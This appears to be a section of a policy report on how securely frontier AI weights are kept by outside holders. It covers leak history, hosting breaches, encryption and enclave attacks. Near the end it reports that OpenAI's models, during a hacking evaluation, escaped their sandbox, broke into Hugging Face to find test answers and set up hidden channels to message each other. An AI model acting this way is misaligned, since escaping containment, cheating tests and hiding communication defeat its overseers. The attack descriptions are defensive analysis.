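The theory of how several parties share the work of defense goes back to Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 paper on public goods. Varian adapted Hirshleifer's work to computer systems and asked how much each party would spend if it considered only its own costs and benefits.

When protection depends on everyone's total effort, or only on the greatest effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others contribute nothing. When protection depends on the weakest effort, anything above the lowest level is wasted, so nobody makes more effort than the party with the least to gain relative to its costs. Hirshleifer had already found that in this weakest-effort case any common level of effort is stable, from zero up to a maximum set by a single participant.

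In an invented example, a developer gains $100 million if the weights stay secret for a year, a partner gains $2 million, and each unit of security effort costs either of them $1 million. Suppose that x units keep the weights secret with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lower of the two efforts. An extra unit is worth buying as long as it adds more than $1 million to the buyer's expected benefit, so the developer would like ln(100), or about 4.6 units, and the partner ln(2), or about 0.7. Because only the lower effort counts, the developer has no reason to buy more than the partner's 0.7 units, and the weights have a 50 percent chance of staying secret. If the two maximized their combined benefit, each would buy about 3.9 units and the chance would be 98 percent.

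Varian also considers what happens if one party moves first, as a developer does when it secures its own systems before sharing a model. Moving first helps little in the weakest-link case. The parties avoid the worst outcomes, in which each does little because the other does little, but the party that cares least still sets the limit on security.

When the developer and the partner hold separate copies, the developer still has to protect its own. If thefts from the two are independent, the developer in the example buys about 3.9 units even though the partner buys only 0.7. The weights then have about a 48 percent chance of staying secret.

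### When only the weakest holder suffers

In many attacks the harm does not spread. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, call this the weakest-target game, in which the attacker compromises whoever has the lowest protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. The game would fit a spammer who wants computers and does not care whose they are. Grossklags and colleagues also apply it to insiders, since a disgruntled employee may know exactly where the least effort would do the most damage.

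The change greatly affects spending. Each participant wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one, and in almost all the settings that Grossklags and colleagues examined, the participants together spend more than is best for the group. In the weakest-link case, they can easily spend too little.

Shared weights combine features of both games. As in the weakest-target game, the thief needs only one copy and takes it from the holder that is easiest to rob. As in the weakest-link game, the loss of secrecy harms everyone who relied on it, so a theft from a customer also harms the developer, however well the developer protected its own copy.

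Blame falls mainly on the holder whose copy leaked. That holder may lose contracts, face lawsuits and have to explain itself to its other customers. A holder that worries only about blame has reason to be more secure than the weakest holder, but little reason to go beyond that. This incentive weakens if nobody can tell which copy leaked.

Grossklags and colleagues also distinguish protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, such as a backup, which makes the loss smaller. A backup cannot restore the secrecy of weights, but a partner can reduce its own losses in other ways, such as by selling several developers' models or capping its liability in the contract. Both steps give the partner less reason to pay for protection without reducing the developer's loss.

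### Holders who wait for one another

Even holders with a lot to lose may not invest in defence if they expect others to fail. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied firms whose risk depends partly on what other firms do, using airline security as their main example. Over a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms have two stable outcomes, in which either all of them invest or none do. In some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

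The formula for independent thefts gives the same pattern for weights. Suppose that each of 20 holders would lose $10 million if the weights leaked from anywhere, and that each can spend $400,000 a year to cut its own risk of theft from 10 to 1 percent. This spending helps a holder only in years when the other 19 copies all stay safe, because otherwise the weights leak anyway. If the other 19 holders have invested, there is an 83 percent chance that all their copies stay safe, and the spending cuts the holder's expected loss by $744,000. If none have, the chance is 13.5 percent and the spending cuts the expected loss by only $122,000. A holder therefore invests if the others do, but not otherwise.

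*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) examines events that can happen only once, which is a fair description of a public leak. It gives conditions for tipping, where a few decisions to invest lead the rest to follow. In the example, investing becomes worthwhile for a holder once 13 of the other 19 have invested. A developer that can require that many partners by contract to invest may not need to require it of the others.

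The example leaves out the attacker's choice of target, which matters particularly for theft. In an earlier working paper, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) treated theft protection as a different kind of problem from airline or computer security. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may go next door, so one household's protection can increase its neighbors' risk. The same may happen with shared weights, except that a well-defended holder is also harmed when the thief steals them from another holder.

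### A holder with little to lose

Both theories predict trouble when a holder bears only a small part of the harm from a leak. A cloud company that loses a copy does not bear the developer's loss of its lead over competitors. Neither company bears the harm that strangers later do with the model, so even the developer's own calculation leaves out the public's share. RAND similarly warns that a purely internal security process causes difficulties once an organization's responsibility extends beyond its own financial interests.

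A holder with a small stake in the weights may still protect them well because it has other reasons to spend on security. Los Alamos protects its classified network because of nuclear weapons, and that also protects OpenAI's model. A large cloud company has thousands of other customers who help pay for its guards and engineers. The prediction that holders with a small stake will make little effort fits best where they must buy protection specifically for the weights, such as special hardware or extra staff checks. It also fits small customers that have nothing else a serious spy would want.

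The developer can also pay its partner to improve security. In the example of the developer and its partner, raising the partner's effort to the joint optimum would leave the partner about $2.3 million worse off and the developer almost $45 million better off. The difficulty is making sure the partner does the work after taking the money.

Liability can help, but Varian shows that its form matters. If a partner must pay for every leak, whatever it did to prevent one, the developer recovers its losses in full and has no reason to spend on its own defenses. That is harmless if only one party needs to make an effort, but in the weakest-link case both must. Varian therefore favors a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if its effort fell short of a standard of care, set at the level that is best for the group. A contract could apply this rule to weights by naming specific security measures.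 The rule would work less well if damages exceeded what the partner could pay, or if nobody could check whether the partner had met the standard.

As well as the courts, Kunreuther and Heal consider insurance, fines, subsidies, regulation and third-party inspections as ways to make firms take account of the harm they cause others. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* describes their approach as a combination of regulation, insurance and inspection that moves firms towards protection at a reasonable cost. Once every firm has invested in protection, none has a reason to stop. This is less certain for weights, because a holder can let staff training or monitoring lapse without outsiders noticing.

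### Why so many weak points go unexploited

Most people on the internet are not victims of attacks, as they would be if attackers always found the weakest point. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) examines why. In one survey it cites, 90 percent of users shared passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who have an account hijacked at under 5 percent a year.

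They answer that a mass attacker has to make money on average across everyone attacked. Suppose that 1 percent of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of users and the bank username for 1 percent. The attacker gets into one account per million people tried. If 100 attackers use the same trick, they all get into the same account and have to share what is in it. The careless user is safe because finding that user costs more than the account is worth.

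If this argument applied to weights, a holder with poor defences might keep its copy safe for years because nobody found it worth attacking. It would then be much less likely to be compromised than its defences suggest, and the weakest-holder claim would exaggerate the danger.

Florêncio and Herley's model excludes persistent state-style attackers, anyone after a single target, and anyone who values the asset beyond its market price. They also consider an attacker who wants one particular victim. That attacker uses whichever method has the highest chance of success for its cost, so the victim cannot safely neglect any defense. Herley also accepts that defending against every attack can be appropriate where security needs are very high.

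A thief of weights also avoids a mass attacker's main problem, which is finding the few people worth attacking. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the attacker needs clues that are 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. A thief of weights has a short list of holders, all of whom have the weights. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives two conditions for attacking individuals profitably: their value must be visible, and it must be concentrated in a few of them. A frontier model meets both very well. Several thieves can also use the same weights at once, so competition hurts them less than it hurts thieves emptying the same bank account, although it would lower the price of a copy.

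Banks stop or reverse many fraudulent payments, which protects customers whose own security failed. *Weakest Link Fallacy* argues more generally that a well-designed system does not fail when its weakest link does. Its example is a card system that blacklists abused cards, so that each stolen card is useful only for a short time, but nobody can blacklist stolen weights.

Two parts of the objection do apply here, mainly to criminals. One is that access is hard to turn into money. Herley notes that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Criminals with stolen weights need a buyer, a victim to extort, or enough hardware to run the model and a profitable use for it. A rival or a state can use the model directly, so the same copy is worth more to them.

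Attackers ignore a target if an easier alternative will do. Criminals who want a capable model may be able to download one whose developer has published the weights, or open an account under a false name. These options protect every holder from people who only need something similar. An attacker who wants this particular model still has to get it from one of the holders, and will find it easier to steal from a badly defended one.

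A weak holder may therefore have avoided attack only because its copy has not yet been valuable enough to justify one. In the first example, the criminals did not attack the cloud company when a copy was worth $20 million to them. With the same defenses, costs and penalties, attacking it becomes profitable once a copy is worth more than $100 million.

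## What leaks and breaches show about copies held by outsiders

RAND has said that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked irretrievably, referring to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model known as Miqu in 2024. Both became public after their developers had given copies to outsiders, so they are the closest thing to a historical test of the claim that shared weights are only as secure as their weakest authorized holder.

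### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It offered the weights case by case to academics, industrial laboratories, and researchers in government and civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Applicants filled in an online form, and the license allowed only noncommercial research. Approved applicants could download the complete model, and little except the license then stopped them from passing it on.

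About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a link on the message board 4chan to two versions of LLaMA, including the largest. The link led to a torrent. Everyone who downloads a file this way also supplies pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

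The leaker left a unique identifier in the files, a code meant to track down leakers, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Meta named nobody in its statement to Vice but said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, so the leaker may have been an approved researcher or someone who deceived Meta into sending a copy. The models may also have leaked by more than one route. A GitHub user known as shawwn, whom The Verge interviewed about the leak, reported downloading them from Facebook, not from 4chan.

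Meta asked websites to remove the files. After Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), GitHub acted against a whole network of 403 linked repositories, because Meta alleged that most of the copies infringed as much as the original. These requests could not remove the files from the torrent or from anyone's hard drive, and they mostly affected people who respected the law. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that Stanford researchers who had built a variant called Alpaca were holding back its weights while they talked to Meta, whereas bad actors would use the leaked model. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that Meta did not stop sharing models with researchers.

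In a June 2023 letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticized the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers query the model through an interface or run it in a restricted environment hosted by Meta, either of which would have left Meta as the only holder.

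What the LLaMA leak proves depends partly on how many people received the files. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta had approved 1,000 people and that each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak would then be 99.3 percent, even though every recipient was quite trustworthy. LLaMA may have leaked because one recipient was unusually careless or hostile, or because there were so many recipients that a leak was almost certain. The strong form of the weakest-holder claim fits only the first explanation.

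### Miqu

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users soon suspected that the model came from the French company Mistral because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had built the model quickly on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers. The model was old by the time it leaked, and Mensch said it had been "distributed quite openly".

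The leaked copy was quantized, meaning each weight used fewer bits than in the original, and it carried a watermark. Neither prevented people from running it. A watermark can show where a copy came from, and if each customer's copy has a different one, it can show which customer leaked it. Mensch did not say whether Mistral identified the customer this way.

The leaked copy was valuable even though it was old and compressed. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* summarized early user tests in which the copy matched or outperformed Mistral's best openly published model in most comparisons. On one benchmark, it beat every model except GPT-4.

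Mistral apparently made no attempt to have the files removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face post that the poster "might consider attribution". Removal would probably have achieved little. When one user proposed it in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, another promised to upload the files again, and a third said they planned to share them by torrent.

### Did the weakest holder leak them?

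Both cases fit the weak form of the claim, since in each an outsider's copy leaked and the defenses around the developer's own servers made no difference. They are much poorer evidence for the strong form, because nobody outside Meta or Mistral knew how secure the various recipients were before the leak. Calling whichever holder leaked the weights the weakest one would make the claim true by definition, and no leak could count against it. A test would need a ranking of the holders by security, made in advance, and a record of leaks long enough to show whether they came mostly from the least secure holders.

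Someone with permission to have the files leaked Miqu, and perhaps LLaMA as well. RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model below SL3, so a customer could meet the whole SL2 benchmark and still have an employee who leaks the weights, as an employee of Mistral's customer did. A developer that checks its partners' defenses only against outsiders would miss this risk.

Marking the copies did not prevent either leak. A mark raises an attacker's chance of getting caught, which deters only people who know about the mark, expect the developer to act on it, and have something to lose. If a foreign intelligence service never publishes its copy, the developer never gets to read the mark.

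Both developers had also chosen to take the risk. After the leak, Meta defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness, and Mistral had handed out a model that it was about to surpass. The recipients' controls were weak partly because the developers did not demand stronger ones. OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos under armed guard, a very different arrangement, so the LLaMA leak is weak evidence of how likely that copy is to leak.

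### Closed weights in 2025 and 2026

No theft or leak of a closed frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 is publicly known. The nearest case involves Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release and offered to about 40 companies in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, citing a Bloomberg investigation, that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

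One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training services. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its vendors' systems.

The group reportedly gained use of the model rather than a copy of it, although the headline calls this a leak. Anthropic could therefore still cut the group off in principle, whereas Meta could not cut off people who had downloaded LLaMA once it was on a torrent. The breach involved two outside companies, neither of which needed to hold the weights. Information from one made access through the other more useful. Counting each holder's weaknesses separately would miss this combination.

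David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access and that a leak became more likely with each person added. This is the argument from numbers applied to users. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model if a random chat group could get in, but this is a guess that nothing in the reporting directly supports.

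### Companies that host AI models

Direct evidence about outside holders' defenses is easier to find than evidence of theft. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI hardware industry, tested 25 cloud providers and 32 of their computing clusters between April and July 2026. The providers were mainly neoclouds, younger companies that specialize in renting out AI processors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent from neoclouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the results.

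The testers began as ordinary customers and used only flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. On various providers' systems, they could see information about other customers, break out of the software container meant to confine them, and read other customers' data. The exposed customers included banks, universities, AI laboratories, and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies.

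At one provider, customers shared the software that controlled the cluster, much of it was more than two years out of date, and the program that manages each machine was reachable from the public internet. Nanos and colleagues found three possible ways to run their own code inside another customer's environment. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account that the provider had set up for them. The system's other customers included a company that sells access to open-weight models.

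Another provider gave its customers a monitoring page with an access key that could read every customer's logs. At a third, a network setting let the testers list 532 machines and connections, some belonging to other customers. Every provider either confirmed in writing that it had fixed the problems or let the testers check the fixes, within the testers' 90-day limit.

Nobody stole weights in these tests, and the examples come from individual providers, so they don't show how often such failures occur across the industry. SemiAnalysis also sells research on these companies and uses the article to promote its own auditing tool. Still, the team needed only public information and a few months to carry out attacks that would be well within the means of RAND's OC3 attackers, and some perhaps within those of OC2. If a developer had kept readable weights in the worst of these environments, an attacker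 who rented neighboring machines might have reached them.

Frontier developers mostly do not use neoclouds in this way. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent whole machines without the provider's software, trust no part of the system by default, and generally give the provider only read access to its own systems. This removes the danger from other customers on the same machine but not every danger from the provider. Many AI servers contain a network card that is itself a small computer with its own memory and operating system. If a provider leaves the card at its default setting, a customer with full control of the server can alter the card's software, and the changes survive when the provider wipes the server for the next customer. The testers found at least one machine that was vulnerable to this, although they had checked only a handful of providers for it.

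Security also varied within a single company. Microsoft's Azure, one of the better-rated providers, passed several version checks in one environment, but a driver in another was older than the recommended minimum. A holder's security therefore depends partly on the cluster and the time, so an audit of one site can't establish how secure the others are.

### The Fireworks breaches

In October 2026 criminals twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. In the first breach, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, the intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). They took account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Secrets here are passwords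 and digital keys that give programs access to other systems. Fireworks attributes the first breach to a known criminal group seeking money.

The second breach began on October 23, when intruders attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that company's systems to reach the machines and run their own program on them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists internal data, billing information, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data among what they reached. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

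There is no report that either breach exposed the weights of a closed frontier model. The "incomplete models" came from customers' accounts, and Fireworks has not described them further. Notion, a software company whose customers were affected, had used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The second breach shows more about how risk passes through suppliers. Notion had chosen Fireworks, and Fireworks had chosen the cloud company, so the attack on Notion's data started with a company two steps away. A developer that shares weights with a holder may be in the same position. The holder's risk of compromise depends on every supplier that can reach its machines, and when several holders use the same supplier, their risks are correlated.

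Notion learned of the incident on November 2, nine days after the intruders reached the development machines. On November 6 it learned that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data. Notion disconnected its systems and deleted the data it had stored with Fireworks. Those steps limit further losses when data keeps changing, but they would not help with weights that a thief had already copied.

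Criminals who break into AI companies may not be looking for weights. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total for some victims. Stolen access is easier to turn into money than stolen weights. A hosting company may therefore suffer many breaches without losing any weights, so the number of breaches is a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

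### Losses through suppliers outside AI

Other fields have a longer record of attackers reaching a well-guarded organization's secrets through a supplier. RAND's catalog includes the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers based in China used a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of records from security clearance forms.

Here the supplier was a way into the larger organization's own systems. A supplier can also lose a copy it holds itself, which is closer to the case of shared weights. OpenAI used an outside company, Mixpanel, to analyze traffic on its website for developers. A breach at Mixpanel exposed data about users of OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI said the incident involved no unauthorized access to its own infrastructure. OpenAI's defenses, however good, did not cover the data Mixpanel held.

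Sometimes a breach passes through a longer chain of companies and affects many victims. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ breached Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems. RAND reports that this let the group reach 366 companies. By relying on Okta for specialist protection, its customers also came to depend on a vendor that few of them had probably heard of.

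None of these cases shows how likely weights are to be leaked or stolen. Personal records are small enough to copy quickly, and many people need to read them in ordinary business. Frontier weights are much larger, and hardly anyone needs to see the numbers themselves, so a holder can restrict them more tightly. But attacks through a supplier's credentials or administrators work the same way whatever the files contain.

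### Breaches that began at the developer or a large company

Breaches have hit organizations with strong security as well as careless customers and small suppliers, so the record only partly supports the usual picture of a strong developer and weak outsiders. RAND notes severe breaches at organizations that had invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Lapsus$ took source code from Microsoft, and Microsoft's own AI researchers separately exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data by accident, which is more space than a frontier model needs.

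Large companies can also put smaller ones at risk. Attackers known as Storm-0558 obtained a cryptographic key that let them forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook email service. They used the tokens to enter the accounts of dozens of organizations, and could have done so even if those organizations had made no security mistakes of their own.

A July 2026 breach began inside a frontier developer, when OpenAI's models broke out of the company's research environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside advisers to determine what its models had done in both companies' networks.

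The timeline that Nanos and colleagues compiled suggests that developers are not always the best-defended holders. An AI agent first broke into one of OpenAI's internal software servers on May 8. Other agents then used the server to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI discovered only on July 4, eight weeks after the break-in. OpenAI cleared the server, but the agents had set up a new channel by July 8. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems on July 13, and OpenAI detected the renewed activity on July 19.

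The agents were looking for test answers and did not steal weights. They also started from an unusual position because OpenAI itself had put them inside its network, though a human insider would start there too. If unauthorized activity on an internal server can go unnoticed for eight weeks at a leading developer, that developer may be the weakest holder against some attackers, particularly if it keeps the weights on a busy research network while its partners keep them on isolated machines.

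### What a record without known thefts can rule out

The two known leaks came to light because the people who leaked the weights wanted everyone to have them. Spies keep their thefts secret, so the public record overrepresents recipients who publish weights. If spies copied weights from four developers without anyone noticing, and employees of two customers posted their companies' copies online, the record would show only the two leaks from outside holders, even though four of the six thefts had happened at developers.

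The absence of known thefts of closed weights is also weaker evidence of security than it may seem. Suppose outside holders have kept such weights for a combined 100 years, for example 25 holders for four years each, and each holder faces the same independent risk of theft every year. If every theft became public, a yearly risk above 3 percent would leave less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no thefts. By the same standard, the record would be consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 6 percent if only half of thefts became public, and up to about 30 percent if only one in ten did.

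Even the lowest of these limits, 3 percent, allows a combined risk of 46 percent a year across twenty independent holders. Past risk may also understate future risk, because most of those years would have come before frontier models could find serious software flaws or do a large share of an AI company's research, when they were less worth stealing.

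## Encrypted copies and fragments that cannot be used alone

Anyone who downloaded the leaked LLaMA or Miqu files could run them immediately, but a thief who takes an encrypted file or one piece of a model may be unable to run it. Since p_i is the chance of losing a *usable* copy, encrypting or splitting the weights can lower it even if the holder is just as easy to steal from.

### An encrypted copy from storage to use

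Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can read it. RAND includes encryption in every security level. At SL1 the keys have at least 128 bits, and at SL2 they have 256 bits and stay in a key management system, which stores keys and uses them for approved people and programs.

| Step | State of the weights | Who could obtain readable weights |
|---|---|---|
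| Storage | Encrypted file on a disk | Anyone who can get the file decrypted, or who finds an unencrypted original or backup |
| Transport | Encrypted file on a network or drive | Anyone who intercepts the file and can get it decrypted |
| Loading | A program receives the key and decrypts the file | Anyone who can alter or imitate that program, or change the rules for releasing the key |
| Use | Readable numbers in the processors' memory | Without special hardware, anyone who controls the machine's operating system |

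*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, points out that ordinary training leaves unencrypted weights on the developer's own machines. For models that need SL4 or SL5, the paper suggests destroying the unencrypted version once an encrypted one exists, or training inside protected hardware from the start. If a developer does neither, its copy may be the only one that a thief can read straight from a disk.

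Encryption does not protect the weights during calculations, so every running copy is readable somewhere inside the machine. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

### Who can have the file decrypted

A thief who has permission to use a key in a key management system can decrypt the weights without knowing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at a developer that keeps both its encrypted weights and its keys with Amazon. The attacker finds the file, identifies which key protects it, edits the rules to allow decryption from the stolen account, and has the system decrypt the file. The example shows that anyone who can edit the rules can in effect read the weights, even if the rules themselves are correct.

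The number of people who have the encrypted file is therefore a poor guide to a holder's risk. A storage technician who can copy the file but cannot get it decrypted is fairly harmless, while an administrator who has never handled the file may be able to decrypt it.

The location of the key system also matters. A cloud company's own system is the most convenient, but the company could bypass the rules, so the developer has to trust it. The developer can avoid relying on the cloud company by running the system on its own machines, but it then has to build the system securely and protect its connection to the holder. The key system can also run inside the protected hardware that runs the model, so that the key never leaves that hardware, but this is difficult to engineer. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key system offline except when a machine needs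 to load the weights.

### The arithmetic of files and keys

Suppose a holder has a 10 percent chance of losing the encrypted file in a year and, if it does, a 5 percent chance of then losing the key to the same thief. Its compromise probability is

p = 10% × 5% = 0.5%

Encryption has cut the risk by a factor of 20, assuming that a thief who already has the file has a 5 percent chance of also getting the key. If one administrator's account controls both, that chance may be close to 100 percent, and p returns to nearly 10 percent. The calculation also leaves out theft from the memory of a running machine. If that has an independent chance of 2 percent, p is about 2.5 percent, and most of the remaining risk comes from memory theft.

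Sharing one key among all holders can undo most of the benefit of encryption. If each holder has its own copy of the key, and all losses of files and keys are independent, a thief can combine a file from one holder with a key from another.

| Number of holders | Chance of theft with a separate key for each | Chance of theft if all have the same key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 9.3% |
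| 20 | 9.5% | 56.4% |

With twenty holders, the shared key makes theft about six times as likely because the key can be lost in so many places. If only the developer kept the shared key, with the same 5 percent chance of losing it, the risk for twenty holders would be 4.4 percent, lower than with separate keys. But losing that key would expose every copy, including any already stolen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with the same key. They add that weights are so large that encrypting many copies with one key could exceed the amount of data the encryption method can safely handle.

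A thief can also store the encrypted file and wait. The key may leak years later, or better computers may break the encryption. If the thief has an independent 5 percent chance of getting the key each year, the chance of getting it within five years is 22.6 percent, and the 0.5 percent risk rises to 2.3 percent. Changing the key protects new copies but not the stolen one, which still opens with the old key. The developer therefore needs to destroy old keys as well as replace them.

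### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing deals with the last two rows of the first table, loading and use. It relies on an enclave, an area of a machine that the hardware seals off from all other software, including the operating system. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a cloud company that hosts a model never needs the key:

1. The developer and the cloud company agree on a program that will load and run the model. They inspect its code and compute a fingerprint of the finished program, which changes if anyone alters the program.
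2. The cloud company starts the program in an enclave and copies in the encrypted weights.
3. The hardware computes the fingerprint of the program it has actually loaded and signs a document containing it. This is the attestation. The document also includes a public key, which lets others send the enclave messages that only it can read.
4. The developer's key system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
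5. If both are correct, the key system encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. The cloud company's software carries the message but cannot read it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave, runs the model and sends out the answers.

The parties also need to know that the finished program matches the code they inspected. If the cloud company builds it alone, the developer cannot rule out that the company added a function that leaks weights. Each party can instead build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

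Attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program is safe. If a developer replaces a flawed version and forgets to withdraw approval of the old fingerprint, an attacker can run the old version and receive the key. Allowing the program to run in debugging mode, which lets outsiders watch it work, would be equally damaging.

Large models also need AI processors (GPUs), which are separate from a server's main processor. *Confidential LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that Nvidia's H100 GPU did not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The unencrypted links are a problem for a frontier model, which may need many GPUs at once. The paper says the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *CloakLM* (2026) agrees about the links but describes the weights in Blackwell's memory as unencrypted, with access controls to keep other software out.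 *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) counts that memory as protected, which does not settle whether it is encrypted. Access controls may be enough against an attacker who works only through software, but encryption would matter against someone who can read the memory chips directly.

### RAND's conditions for SL4

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production. The SL4 benchmark sets three conditions for using it:

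- The enclave includes protection against physical attacks. RAND noted that GPU versions did not yet have this.
- A key generated inside the enclave encrypts the weights, and the enclave alone stores this key.
- The enclave runs only audited, signed code fixed in advance, which outputs the model's responses and nothing else.

In the six steps above, the key comes from a system outside the enclave, so the design does not meet SL4's condition on keys unless that system moves inside. Taken literally, the condition also rules out a key shared by several holders, because a key that never leaves one enclave cannot open a copy in another.

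The condition on code may be easier for a partner to meet than for the developer. A cloud company that only serves a model can run one narrow program for months. Researchers at the developer need to fine-tune the model and study its internals, and RAND notes that much of the existing software for debugging and interpretability gives its users full access to the weights. The weights could therefore be harder to steal from a partner than from the developer's own research department, provided that the partner's hardware can resist physical tampering.

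One of the two storage options in RAND's SL5 benchmark keeps the weights themselves, not just their keys, inside specialized hardware with a tamperproof case. The hardware would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no function for exporting the weights.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of Intel and AMD server processors. It requires physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker must also control the operating system, as Schneier (2025) noted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but the attack then takes only three minutes. WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed shortly before, worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

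TEE.fail can expose data inside the enclave and the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a stolen signing key can run AI work outside Nvidia's protections while the attestation shows that they are on. A machine outside the holder's building might then pass the checks of a system that releases keys to any genuine processor. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to listed machines whose location it knows.

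The manufacturers consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it therefore plans no fix. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to an attack that requires both privileged access and physical access to the motherboard. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also puts such attacks out of scope, and Nvidia does too, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another attack that needs physical access, even though AMD considered that one out of scope too.

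Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. He seems to be right about shared weights. An ordinary cloud customer may worry mostly about hackers and other customers, who never enter the building. A developer that sends a copy to another organization wants protection from the people who work beside the machine every day, such as technicians, and from anyone who bribes them. People disagree about whether a developer's security level should cover a cloud company's own physical access, but hardware does not meet RAND's first condition for SL4 if its makers exclude physical attacks from the threats it is designed to stop. Guards, cameras and locked racks then have to provide the missing protection, and an on-premises customer controls all of these.

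Some newer designs make the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting properties of large AI models, assumes that nobody tampers with memory connections or physically swaps the processors.

Some recent attacks need no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich found in 2026 that a malicious cloud host could use an attack called Fabricked to read and change the protected memory of some AMD systems and forge attestations. The attack worked every time and needed no code inside the victim's enclave, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. AMD treated this one as a flaw to fix, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announces updates for the affected processors and limits the problem to attackers with administrative privileges. The notice mentions a threat to the integrity of protected systems but not a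 loss of secrecy, so it is milder than the press account. A cloud host has administrative privileges, so until it installs the update, its enclaves may not keep the weights from its own staff.

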